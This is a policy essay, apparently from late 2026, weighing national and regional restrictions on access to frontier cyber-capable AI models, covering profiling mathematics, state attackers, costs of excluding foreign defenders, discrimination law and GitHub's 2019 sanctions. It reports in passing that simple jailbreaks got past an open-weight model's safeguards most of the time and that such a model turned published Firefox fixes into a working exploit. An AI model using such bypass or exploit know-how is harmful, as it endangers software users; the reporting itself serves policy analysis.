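Harcourt's main argument in *Against Prediction* (2007) is that watching a high-crime group more closely can increase total crime, even if criminals do no planning. If the police have a fixed number of officers and send more of them to watch one group, they watch everyone else less. Some people in the watched group may stop offending, but some people outside it may start. Total crime rises if the neglected group responds more strongly than the watched one. Suppose extra checks on B deter two attackers, while lighter checks on A encourage three. The reviewers will catch a higher share of the people they examine, but there will be one more attacker than before.

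The argument shows that accurate profiling can backfire, not that it usually does. Harcourt says nobody knows how different groups respond to punishment, but he thinks it's reasonable to guess that groups with higher crime rates respond less. Shalizi, in *Harcourt contra divinationem*, accepts the mathematics and concludes that there is no reason to believe profiling helps in controversial cases. Moskos, reviewing the same book, finds the argument more convincing in theory than in practice. *Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective* (2008) argues instead that profiling is always efficient if the police implement it properly.

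For an access program, Harcourt's argument applies better to extra scrutiny of B than to a ban, because extra scrutiny takes reviewers away from A, while a ban frees the reviewers who used to handle B. The danger with a ban is that the developer may then vet A less carefully. In the invented example, vetting alone lets in an average of 3.6 malicious applicants, 1.6 from A and 2 from B. If the developer bans B but its vetting of A then stops fewer than 55% of attackers, more will get in on average than before the ban.

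#### How much extra scrutiny to give

Press (2009), in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, considered how to allocate checks even when the risk estimates are perfectly accurate. Suppose there is one attacker among N people, and guards repeatedly pick someone for a thorough check without remembering whom they have already checked. Person i has a probability pᵢ of being the attacker, and the guards pick that person with probability qᵢ each time. The average number of checks they need to find the attacker is

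Σ pᵢ ÷ qᵢ

If the guards pick everyone with equal probability, the sum is N. If they pick people in proportion to risk, so that qᵢ = pᵢ, every term is 1 and the sum is again N. Profiling in full proportion to risk is therefore no better than picking everyone with equal probability, because the guards keep rechecking the same innocent people. The best method is to pick people in proportion to the square root of their risk. Someone nine times as risky as the average person then gets three times as many checks, as Scientific American's *Face Value* explains.

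In the invented example, an applicant from B is five times as risky as one from A, so the square-root rule gives applicants from B about 2.2 times as many checks. Finding a particular attacker would then take about 8,640 checks on average, compared with 10,000 under either of the other methods. Using location correctly therefore brings a modest gain, and it requires developers to know the risks accurately, which they rarely do.

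Press's square-root rule applies less well to applications, because a developer keeps records and can avoid checking the same person twice. If it checks everyone from B and then everyone from A, it reaches a given attacker after about 3,200 checks on average, compared with 5,000 in random order. The rule fits repeated spot checks of approved users better, since a user who behaved well last month may not do so this month. In both cases, the developer checks higher-risk groups earlier or more often, and legitimate people from B can still get access.

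### The argument about state-directed attackers

A supporter of a country rule can accept all of this and reply that the invented example uses the wrong attackers. Ordinary criminals live everywhere, but people who work for a hostile state are concentrated in that state, and they may do far more damage. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) says that such groups may have advanced technology, large financial resources and skilled staff. If both points hold, the case for a ban is stronger, because fewer legitimate people lose access for each attacker the ban stops and each attacker would do more harm.

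The Russian group in Anthropic's report took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority and stole the software kit for a drone's vision system. The Changsha group found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in a major security product and wrote working exploits for other security equipment. An access program that helped either group work faster could cause many millions of dollars in damage.

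State groups are no longer the only attackers who can do such damage, however. Anthropic concludes that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an attack. The lone French-speaking hacktivist broke into at least 14 organizations, and the criminals linked to ShinyHunters stole more than a terabyte of data from one company. An attacker's link to a state may still matter a great deal for what they steal and who ends up with it, but it is now a poorer guide to how much they can steal.

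The Changsha group also shows why vetting might fail. Two of its members were computing students. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was applying for an offensive security job at another. On paper he would look much like an ordinary young security researcher. If vetting catches only 20% of attackers like him, and they make up 10% of B's applicants, a ban excludes about 11 legitimate people for each additional attacker it stops. At that ratio, even a fairly modest estimate of the harm would justify the ban.

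A base rate of 10% is hard to believe for a large country's programmers, or for everyone there who might want an ordinary security tool. It is more plausible for a small program that offers the most powerful tools to organizations, if only a few dozen applicants come from the hostile state and many of them do contract work for its government. The relevant base rate is the rate among applicants, so a country rule might make sense for one tier of a program and not for another.

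The reply is weakest when attackers can disguise their location. The Chinese clusters OpenAI reported used VPNs. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes accounts that also used VPNs and promoted a supposed think tank in Israel. If 90% of the state's agents can appear to come from A, the ban in the last calculation excludes about 109 legitimate people for each attacker it excludes, instead of 11. The agents with the most money and training are also the most likely to disguise their location successfully, so the ban would tend to stop the less dangerous ones.

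Like the known distillation campaigns, these are cases that a block failed to stop, so they exaggerate how well disguise works. Disguising a location is also harder in an access program than on a chatbot, because a VPN does not supply a foreign passport or a company with a convincing history. But attackers can target people who already have access. Anthropic says some groups have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted access programs. One Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. If the group had succeeded with a stolen key, the developer would have seen what looked like an approved customer in an approved country.

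A developer that wants to rely on this argument should therefore estimate four things for the tier it means to restrict: the share of applicants from the country who work for the state, how many of them its vetting would miss, how many could pass as coming from elsewhere, and how much more harm they could do with access than without it. The developer should trust the third estimate least, because it will see the agents who disguise themselves badly and may never learn about the rest.

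## Weighing the security cost of excluding defenders abroad

In the invented example of a ban, excluding a legitimate applicant cost $2,000, a figure that counted only the applicant's loss. When the tool finds security flaws, the exclusion also harms other people, including some in the country that made the rule.

### How exclusion abroad weakens security at home

Companies around the world run much of the same software. The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security* explains that most banks rely on many outside software firms, some of which are slow to fix flaws, and that an attacker who finds a flaw in one popular product can use it to get into several banks. If a small firm in Lisbon makes that product and can't get the best tool for checking it, its customers in Chicago share the risk.

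Attackers can break into a company abroad and use its trusted connections to enter an American partner. Flaws may also go unfixed because nobody reports them. Researchers often examine software they don't own, so a Brazilian researcher without a good tool may miss a flaw in an American router. This harm is easy to leave out because nobody can count the reports that researchers never wrote.

The harm from excluding defenders abroad varies greatly with the software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited code library whose lead maintainer lives in Sweden. Excluding curl's maintainers would have weakened security very little, because other AI scanners had already checked the code.

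Shared software also spreads the benefits of a restricted program. Mozilla says its Firefox team used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities, which it fixed in Firefox 150. Users in every country could install that version. An excluded bank therefore gets part of the benefit through ordinary updates, but it doesn't get a scan of the software it wrote itself. Exclusion does the most harm when an organization runs a lot of private code and many others depend on it, as with large banks and power companies.

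### Who lacked access in 2026

Project Glasswing began in April with only one bank among its named partners. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, soon called on the European Union to demand access. According to The Next Web, it argued that banks without Mythos could not realistically test their systems against an attacker who had it. Michael Theurer, a member of its board, told Reuters that Europe had to make "an official request" to the company or to the United States. He also feared that businesses without the technology could come to depend on state assistance, according to it-daily's *Banks worried*.

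The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, was in the same position. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that its president, Christine Lagarde, said in May that the ECB was studying defences against Mythos-guided attacks but was at a disadvantage because it lacked access to the model. Frank Elderson, who helps lead its banking supervision, confirmed that euro-area banks did not have the model either but told them this was "no excuse for inertia", according to Startmag. The ECB could demand defence plans and security tests, but ActuIA's *AI & Banks* notes that it could not supply the model.

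Access differed among allies and even within one country. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested Mythos Preview, but British banks did not have access, which a government adviser called a wake-up call, according to Euronext's *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*. Japan's three largest banks looked likely to get the model before their European rivals. This does not prove that Anthropic had a rule about countries, because it was choosing a few dozen partners and most American banks were not among them either.

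Several things changed over the following months:

- **May:** Anthropic agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from many countries, according to Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026). A briefing can tell supervisors what to expect, but it does not find the flaws in a particular bank's code.
- **June:** Glasswing admitted organizations from allied countries, but after the US order the EU's cybersecurity agency lost the access it had been about to receive.
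- **July:** Mythos 5 returned, at first only to approved US organizations. On 7 July the ECB gave the heads of large euro-area banks until 31 October to submit plans for dealing with AI-enabled attacks, including those using Mythos-class models, as Linklaters (2026) reported.
- **August:** The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong abilities in building exploits. A bank in Frankfurt could now run such a model without asking Anthropic or Washington.

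### The arguments of June 2026

Peter Swire, a Georgia Tech professor who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, argued in Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* that the United States damages its own security if its allies' critical infrastructure is harder to defend. "If major European banks go down, that hurts the United States," he said. He thought the administration had wanted to block everyone, including Americans, and had used export controls because they were the legal tool available.

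Swire also compared the order to US controls on encryption in the early 1990s. The government treated encryption products as munitions, so companies could use products at home that they couldn't share abroad. It loosened many of the rules later that decade. The comparison works well for a model that reviews and repairs code, but less well for one that writes exploits, because encryption can hide a criminal's messages but can't be used to break into a hospital's computers.

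Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, called the order a "very blunt instrument". If customers came to see American companies as unreliable, he expected Chinese companies to capture the market and control how people used the technology "in a very different way". He added that banning something outright means losing control of it, because people find ways around the ban. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former US deputy national cyber director, made a similar prediction in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). She also noted that American security teams employ many people who are not US citizens, so a nationality rule can split a team in an American office.

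Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief, told reporters that if the administration wanted to beat China, the order was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do", according to the Winnipeg Free Press. He exaggerated when he added that almost nobody in the industry believed the order had a factual basis. Poireault (2026), in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*, quotes William Wright, the head of a security firm, who opposed the ban but thought the government's reaction suggested that worries about jailbreaks were real.

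#### The experts' letter

Stamos also signed an open letter dated 14 June to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. It had 54 signatories when Poireault reported on it and soon had more than 100, including people from Adobe, Google and Nvidia. The signatories asked the government to lift the order and commit to an open, scientific way of assessing AI risks.

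According to Newsday, the letter conceded that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into exploits, but said they were "not uniquely good at these tasks". It listed GPT-5.5, other Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 as equally able to identify insecure code. It also said that Chinese models in general were "only months behind the best American models" and that China's government probably had better ones in private, though outsiders cannot check that last claim.

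The letter's two main points are in tension. If other models are just as good, attackers gain little from Mythos, but defenders also lose little without it. Yet the signatories called it dangerous to take "the best capabilities" away from defenders. Both points could be true if Mythos helped defenders more than attackers, so it matters what exactly Mythos did better than other models.

### How the letter's claims stand in December 2026

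#### Whether the models were uniquely good

The research group Epoch AI published its review of the evidence on Mythos three days before the letter. Epoch combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test how well a model builds exploits, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead. Some people had found the two models about equal because they tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview or used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

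The advantage in finding flaws was much less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 large organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered Glasswing partners up to $100 million in usage credits, so the increase may reflect the amount of searching as well as the model's ability. Epoch AI thought the main practical gains were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

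The signatories were therefore right about finding flaws, the ability at issue in the Amazon jailbreak, but wrong about building exploits. That weakens their case somewhat, because attackers most want a model that is better at building exploits. Such a model also helps defenders, who waste less time on false alarms if they can write a working exploit.

By December Mythos 5 was no longer exceptional, at least at attacking networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI on three cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the results:

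| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5, safeguards off |
|---|---|---|
| Small company with antivirus on every machine; model starts inside | Completed 3 of 10 attempts | Completed 2 of 10 |
| Harder version; model starts outside, with no login details | Completed 1 of 10 | Completed none; at best reached step 21 of 23 |
| Well-secured network with no known way in | Completed none of 12 | Completed none of 12 |

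AISI ran too few attempts to rule out modest differences. The networks also had no staff trying to stop the attack, and AISI did not test exploit development. But Kimi did not refuse any of the tasks, and each successful run on the harder version of the company network cost about $42.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models, however, broke into the well-secured network in every run they completed. Anyone citing the June letter today to argue against restricting a model that strong would be relying on evidence about a weaker one.

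#### Whether Chinese models were only months behind

This claim is still right. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, and estimates put them 4 to 8 months behind the frontier. One estimate comes from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Epoch AI measured the gap in general ability, while AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured it in security.

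| Estimate | Models behind the frontier | Abilities compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, spring 2026 | Leading open-weight models since January | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Security | 4–7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Security | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Attacks on simulated networks | About 4½ months |

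For most of 2025, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in security, so the gap had narrowed by July and has stayed roughly the same since.

A lag of "only months" can still be a large difference in ability. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on 41 flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The leading models achieved the most serious outcome, an exploit that lets the attacker run any code on the victim's machine, for 20 of the flaws on average. Kimi K3, which was a few months behind them, achieved it for none.

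### The case for a head start

Supporters of a restricted period accept that other models will catch up, but they want defenders to use the time before that happens. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) give Anthropic's version of the argument, that Project Glasswing let trusted defenders find thousands of flaws before attackers had a similar model. The letter's claim about Chinese models can support this argument, because a lag of months also gives defenders time to make repairs.

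The delay may also slow hostile users, who use the models available to them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model in 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. A developer can watch for such users on its own servers and close their accounts. Once an open-weight model matches the restricted one, those controls no longer protect anyone from that capability. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past the safeguards on Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 64–100% of the time and never succeeded against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but its claim that open-weight models are weakly protected is consistent with AISI's experience.

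A few months matter more when abilities are growing fast. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a British government assessment that AI's cyber capabilities double every four months. On that estimate, attackers whose models are four months behind the leading ones have half the capability. The argument is strongest for a model such as GPT-6 Astra, which can do things that openly available models can't yet. Josh Kamdjou, who runs an email security company, told Bloomberg Government that restricting Mythos might be unnecessary but that more harmful models might one day justify restrictions.

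All of this supports giving a strong model to a limited number of defenders first, but it is not enough to justify choosing them all from one country. Adding a German bank to a list of 200 partners leaves attackers without the model unless the bank misuses it, leaks it or lets someone steal its access. A supporter of a regional restriction has to argue that foreign partners are more likely to do one of these things even after vetting, or that the developer cannot vet them well enough.

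#### What would show that a delay worked

The number of flaws that partners found is weak evidence, because a flaw is dangerous until someone writes a fix and users install it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, show how much installation matters. They gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. With $1,000 of computing, the model could work out the underlying flaws and build a website that could read the files of anyone who visited it. The attack worked on six recent releases.

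A period of restricted access can help, because fixes are safer to publish while fewer attackers have a model that can reverse-engineer them. Once a comparable open-weight model is available, attackers can use any fix that has not yet reached users to find the flaw it repairs.

A lack of disasters is also hard to interpret. In October the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open-weight in April, because GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little seemed to have changed. But we would also expect little change if Glasswing had repaired the worst flaws in time. A wave of critical disclosures followed, which some called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it. Disclosures are hard to interpret too, because defenders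 produce many of them.

Better evidence would come from comparing software that Glasswing partners checked with similar software that nobody checked. If the delay worked, attackers who got GLM-5.3 in August should have had less success against the first group. Investigators would need to know when each product's maker found the flaws, when most users had installed the fixes, and whether an older model could have found the same flaws on the same budget. Comparing banks that got access late with similar banks that got it early could isolate the effect of a regional restriction. If the late group suffered more successful attacks, the exclusion harmed their security. Leaks or stolen accounts following early access abroad would support the restriction.

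### Whether excluded researchers moved to open-weight models

Open-weight models are attractive to anyone who has just lost access to another model. AISI calls them a dependable base because providers can't change or withdraw copies that people already have. RUSI predicts that exclusion will push more countries towards open-weight models.

Plenty of evidence shows that open-weight models are popular outside the United States. RUSI notes that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded model family on the sharing site Hugging Face, that Singapore's national AI program builds on it, and that Huawei markets DeepSeek in Africa and Latin America. But this evidence concerns AI in general, and people also choose open-weight models because they are cheap and can be run privately. On AISI's security tasks, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per solved task, compared with $15.17 for the Claude model it matched. Many signatories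 of the June letter already used open-source models in their security work, so that use isn't a response to the order.

Nobody appears to have shown that security researchers switched models because a regional restriction excluded them. The US order lasted only 18 days, which was probably too short to produce a clear shift, and no open-weight model then matched Mythos. A useful study would track which tools researchers used before and after they lost access or failed to get it, and compare them with colleagues who kept access. Public reports of security flaws could also help if researchers named the model they used.

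Switching has become easier. In June an excluded researcher would have had to accept a model 4 to 7 months behind. By late November she could download one that matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. If she did, her work would be as legitimate as before, but no developer could see it, warn her about a mistake or stop someone else from doing the same thing for a criminal purpose.

### Comparing the two sides

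To compare the costs and benefits of excluding a group of defenders, a developer can put both sides in the same units. The exclusion does more good than harm if

D × A > M × N × V × (1 − S) × (1 + K)

- **D** is the number of months by which the exclusion delays attackers, and **A** is the average harm it prevents in each of those months.
- **M** is the number of months for which the exclusion lasts, and **N** is the number of legitimate defenders it keeps out. The developer can estimate N from the applications it turns away, plus the organizations that would have applied.
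- **V** is what each defender would lose per month without any substitute, and **S** is the share of that loss that other tools prevent.
- **K** is the further loss to people at home for each dollar that the excluded defender loses. It is high for a supplier whose software runs in American hospitals and close to zero for a company with few connections.

Suppose a developer excludes 200 foreign organizations for five months. Without a substitute, each would lose $50,000 worth of security a month, but other tools prevent 40% of that loss. Each remaining dollar of loss costs people in the developer's home country another 50 cents, so the total cost is $45 million. If the exclusion delays attackers for all five months, it has to prevent $9 million of harm a month to break even. If attackers get access through a front company after one month, it has to prevent $45 million of harm in that month.

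Better substitutes reduce both the cost of an exclusion and the harm it prevents, because attackers can use many of the same tools as defenders. If other tools prevent 90% of the defenders' loss, the cost falls to $7.5 million. An exclusion can also continue after it stops delaying attackers. If an equally good open-weight model arrives after five months, substitutes then prevent 90% of the loss, and the developer keeps the rule for another seven months, defenders and their partners lose a further $10.5 million without any further delay to attackers.

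The figures are invented, but the four factors can be compared even without prices:

| Factor | Excluding foreign partners from Mythos 5, June 2026 | The same exclusion, December 2026 | Excluding them from a model as strong as GPT-6 Astra, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay available | About 5 months, until Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out | Little or none for network attacks; unknown for exploit development | Probably until some time in 2027 |
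| Defenders excluded | Foreign Glasswing partners and those about to join | The same, plus any new applicants | All foreign applicants |
| Substitutes | GPT-5.5, and open-weight models 4–7 months behind | An open-weight model that performs comparably on simulated networks | Weaker models only |
| Shared systems | Heavy for banks and software vendors | The same | The same |

The third case is the hardest because the delay is most valuable when defenders have no good substitute. AISI expects today's strongest closed models to have open-weight equivalents during 2027, so a developer that restricts such a model can at least estimate when the benefit will end and set the rule to expire then. Until then, the developer can use K to help decide whom to admit first. A European payments company that handles transfers for hundreds of American banks has a much stronger claim to access than its location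 would suggest.

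## Judging whether a regional rule is fair

A regional restriction can prevent more harm than it causes and still wrong some of the people it excludes. Comparing total harms and benefits does not explain why a careful security researcher in Hong Kong should be the one harmed. Whether the rule is fair to her depends on when a developer may refuse someone because of facts about other people who live in the same place.

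The developer can refuse access with less proof than a court needs to convict someone, because losing a more permissive model is not a punishment and nobody has a general right to one. But the applicant may lose work because of the refusal, so she can reasonably ask for a reason that applies to her.

### Statistical discrimination

Economists speak of statistical discrimination when someone uses a group's average to judge one of its members, without necessarily disliking the group. Edmund Phelps described the basic case in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (1972). An employer gives applicants a test that measures ability imperfectly, and combines each score with what it knows about the applicant's group:

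estimate = w × own score + (1 − w) × group average

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the test is more reliable. Suppose a developer scores applicants for trustworthiness, and the average is 60 in region A and 50 in region B. Two applicants, one from each region, both score 80. If w is 0.3, the developer's estimates are 66 and 59. If w is 0.8, they are 76 and 74, so location makes little difference when the developer has good evidence about each applicant.

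Phelps also showed that two groups with the same average can get different treatment if the test is less reliable for one of them. Suppose both regions average 60, but the developer can check records from A well (w = 0.8) and records from B badly (w = 0.3). An applicant who scores 80 gets an estimate of 76 if they are from A and 66 if they are from B, while an applicant who scores 40 gets 44 if from A and 54 if from B. Poor vetting therefore hurts the best applicants from B and helps the worst.

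In *The Theory of Discrimination* (1973), Kenneth Arrow explained how such judgements can become self-fulfilling. If employers expect little from a group, its members gain less from training, so fewer of them train. Similarly, security researchers without the best tools may find fewer flaws and publish less, so they have a shorter record to show the next time a developer asks for one.

But Phelps's employer always looks at the score, whereas a country ban sets w to zero for everyone from that country, however good their evidence. His model explains why a developer might ask more of applicants from B, but it supports a ban only if no evidence they could offer would be enough, or if checking it would cost too much.

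### Schauer's defence of generalizations

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defended judging by group in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). He asks that a generalization have a statistical basis, meaning that the trait is more common inside the group than outside it, even if most members lack it. US rules at the time made airline pilots stop flying at 60, although many older pilots were fit to fly. Schauer argues that such a rule can be reasonable because individual tests cost money and can also be wrong.

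Schauer adds that supposedly individual judgements also rest on generalizations. A developer that trusts someone with ten years of published research is assuming that people with such records are seldom criminals. But he does not approve of every accurate generalization. He thinks a society may have good reason to rely less on ethnicity in airport searches, even though this gives up some accuracy, because people already rely on ethnicity too much.

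The usual objection to regional rules is that people deserve to be judged on evidence about themselves. Benjamin Eidelson argues in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) that we should give reasonable weight to evidence of how someone has chosen to live, if we can get it and it is relevant. This explains why a research record, which reflects the researcher's own choices, seems a fairer basis for judgement than a birthplace, even if both predict misuse equally well.

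Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen replies that treating people as individuals should mean using all the relevant information about them, which can include statistics about their group. That seems right, but it does little to justify a ban, which relies on one fact about a person and ignores nearly all the other relevant information.

Suppose the developer has confirmed the Hong Kong researcher's identity, read ten years of her reports, and spoken to two foreign companies that fixed flaws she found. Schauer's argument about the effort of assessing people individually no longer applies, because the developer has already assessed her. His argument about mistakes still has some force, but not much when the evidence comes from companies that her government doesn't control. On either view the developer should probably admit her.

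The answer changes if the applicant works for a company that her government can compel, because her record doesn't remove that risk. Refusing her then implies nothing bad about her character, though it harms her just as much.

### Three different complaints

People who call a regional rule unfair may mean that it is inaccurate, that it burdens them for something they can't change, or that it adds to a disadvantage they already have, and each complaint needs a different answer.

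An applicant who says the rule is inaccurate is making the factual claim that people from her country are no riskier than others, or that vetting already removes the difference. The developer can answer with figures on misuse among equally vetted users. If the figures support her, the developer should drop the rule.

Someone can accept that a regional rule is accurate and still object that she never chose her country. Better figures do not answer that objection. Lack of choice alone does not make a rule unfair, or age limits would be unfair too. But an age limit burdens nearly everyone at some point, whereas a nationality rule can burden the same people for life. The developer could answer her by offering a route to access that depends on things she can do, such as building a track record or finding a sponsor. Otherwise, it would have to show that nothing she could do would reduce the danger.

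A researcher in a poor country may also have lower pay, a passport that limits which conferences she can attend, and no large employer to apply on her behalf. Even requirements that are the same for everyone can add to these disadvantages. The paid plan and physical security key that OpenAI requires take a larger share of a salary in Nairobi than in Boston. Deborah Hellman argues in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2018) that we have a reason not to make an earlier injustice worse, even if we did not cause it. A serious enough danger can outweigh that reason.

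A developer could answer this last complaint by paying for the key or accepting a national ID card instead of a passport. Attacks do great damage to hospitals and local governments with little money for security. The developer could also point this out in reply, but it is also an argument for getting these institutions the defensive tools.

### What discrimination law covers

The law covers only some of these complaints. It usually treats national origin, citizenship and location differently, and it often protects only people inside the country or bloc that made it.

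#### Employees and export controls

In US employment law, national origin includes birthplace, ancestry, native language and being seen as foreign, while citizenship status includes immigration status. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Types Of Discrimination* explains that the Immigration and Nationality Act protects citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and recent permanent residents from hiring decisions based on citizenship status. The U.S. Code (2020) makes an exception if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires a distinction by citizenship status.

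Export controls let employers draw a narrower distinction between workers than many employers think. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024), "U.S. persons" at US companies can use controlled items without government authorization. The term covers citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum. An employer might need authorization for anyone else, so it can ask about the status of workers whose jobs involve controlled items, but it cannot use export rules as a reason to hire only citizens.

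Until at least September 2021, General Motors wrongly required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport for its export checks before they could work there. Permanent residents are U.S. persons, so the company did not need authorization for them. From July 2019 to May 2021, it also combined the export check with its check of permission to work, and asked newly hired noncitizens for unnecessary documents. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Agreement with General Motors and Announces a New Resource* describes the 2023 settlement, in which General Motors agreed to pay $365,000, separate the two checks, train its staff and accept monitoring.

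An AI developer under an order like the June 2026 one could easily repeat the mistake by collecting passports from all its staff. It should ask only the people who handle the controlled model, and only whether they are U.S. persons.

But enforcement varies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Sues SpaceX for Discriminating Against Asylees and Refugees in Hiring* announced a 2023 lawsuit over a similar misreading of export law. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ drops case against SpaceX for discriminatory hiring practices against immigrants* (2025) records that the department moved to drop the case for good in February 2025. SpaceX had already won an injunction on constitutional grounds unrelated to whether it had discriminated.

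#### Customers in the United States

Applicants to an access program are customers, so they would have to sue under a different law. Section 1981, a civil rights statute, gives everyone within US jurisdiction the same right to make contracts. Seyfarth's *18th Annual Workplace Class Action Report* (2022) describes a Section 1981 suit against a bank that offered credit cards and loans only to citizens and permanent residents. The bank argued that it could rely on immigration status, and the court denied its motion. A developer that turned away noncitizens in California might face a similar suit, but a researcher in Nairobi probably couldn't bring one.

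Sanctions give companies more protection. Farshad Abdollah Nia, an Iranian citizen living in the United States, had a Bank of America credit card. The bank periodically asks citizens of heavily sanctioned countries to prove that they don't live there. It mistakenly told Nia that one immigration form counted as permanent proof, and it accepted the form from him. A few months later it asked for new proof, and it closed his account in October 2019 when he did not provide any.

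In April 2026 a federal appeals court ruled for the bank in *Nia v. Bank of America, N.A.* Judge VanDyke (2026) explained that sanctions law protects companies that act in good faith to comply with it, even when they take steps it does not require, such as checking customers by citizenship. Nia had cited guidance from bank regulators against treating all foreigners as a higher risk of money laundering. The court replied that the bank was managing a different risk, its own liability if it served someone living in Iran.

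A company can therefore choose a rule itself and still have legal protection because the rule serves a legal duty. A developer could probably use this defence for checks designed around US sanctions, but would have much more trouble using it for a rule meant to keep competitors out.

#### Customers in Europe

The European Union's Race Equality Directive forbids racial and ethnic discrimination in services, but does not cover different treatment based on nationality. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender had asked a Danish citizen for extra identification because his driving licence showed that he was born in Bosnia. The EU's Court of Justice held that country of birth alone was not enough to establish ethnic origin, so the directive did not forbid the request.

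A separate EU regulation from 2018 stops many businesses from refusing customers because they live in another EU country. A developer that served France but not Romania would have to consider it, but the regulation doesn't protect people in Hong Kong.

Some national laws go further. Britain's Equality Act counts nationality as part of race, and Blackstone Solicitors' *How to deal with Bank Account Closures* cites the Act's section on services when advising Iranian customers. A resident of Britain refused service because of her passport would therefore have a stronger claim than someone refused because she lives abroad. Most people excluded by a supported-country list have no such law to rely on, so the developer has to judge whether its rule is fair without expecting a court to correct it.

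### GitHub's restrictions in 2019

In July 2019, GitHub, where developers store and share code, closed paid accounts and private repositories (code collections only chosen people can see) to users in Iran, Syria and Crimea, which were under US sanctions. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub Blocks Iran, Syria and Crimea-Based Users* (2019) reports that Anatoliy Kashkin, a Russian developer in Crimea, said he might have to stop maintaining his free game launcher. GitHub did not warn users beforehand because it believed US law forbade advance notice.

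GitHub's *Global software collaboration in the face of sanctions* (2019) says the company restricted people by location or residence, not by "nationality or heritage". GitHub kept public repositories open, while other companies had blocked sanctioned countries entirely. But Hamed Saeedi, a developer in Iran, wrote in a post reproduced by Nexa, an internet research centre in Turin, that GitHub had targeted people by nationality and had given them no chance to back up their work. Because he lived in Iran, his own case is consistent with a restriction based on either residence or nationality.

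Restricted GitHub users could see their private code again if they made it public. That is a nuisance for someone with a hobby project, but it would be dangerous for a security researcher with notes on an unrepaired flaw. According to GitHub, its current rules still bar users under some trade restrictions from downloading private code.

A company has some control even over a restriction that the law requires, because it can apply for a licence and keep offering the services the law allows. In January 2021, GitHub's *Advancing developer freedom* announced that the company had a US licence to offer all its services in Iran. GitHub reopened private and paid services in Syria more than four years later, after the United States eased its restrictions. Service is still limited in Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk.

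Fan, Hovhannisyan and colleagues (2024) studied the affected developers in *The Impact of Sanctions on GitHub Developers and Activities*. Of 5,743 users in Iran who had joined before the restrictions or in the year they began, 34% stopped contributing, and about 96% of those came back after the licence. But the researchers had excluded everyone with no activity in 2022, so most people who left for good were never in the sample, and the study can't show how many did.

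Fan and colleagues also say that the 3,748 users who kept contributing found a way around the restrictions, but many of them may have kept working in public repositories, which GitHub had never closed to them. The clearest finding is that about a third of the developers in the study, all active enough to be on GitHub in 2022, stopped contributing during the restrictions.

### Banks and de-risking

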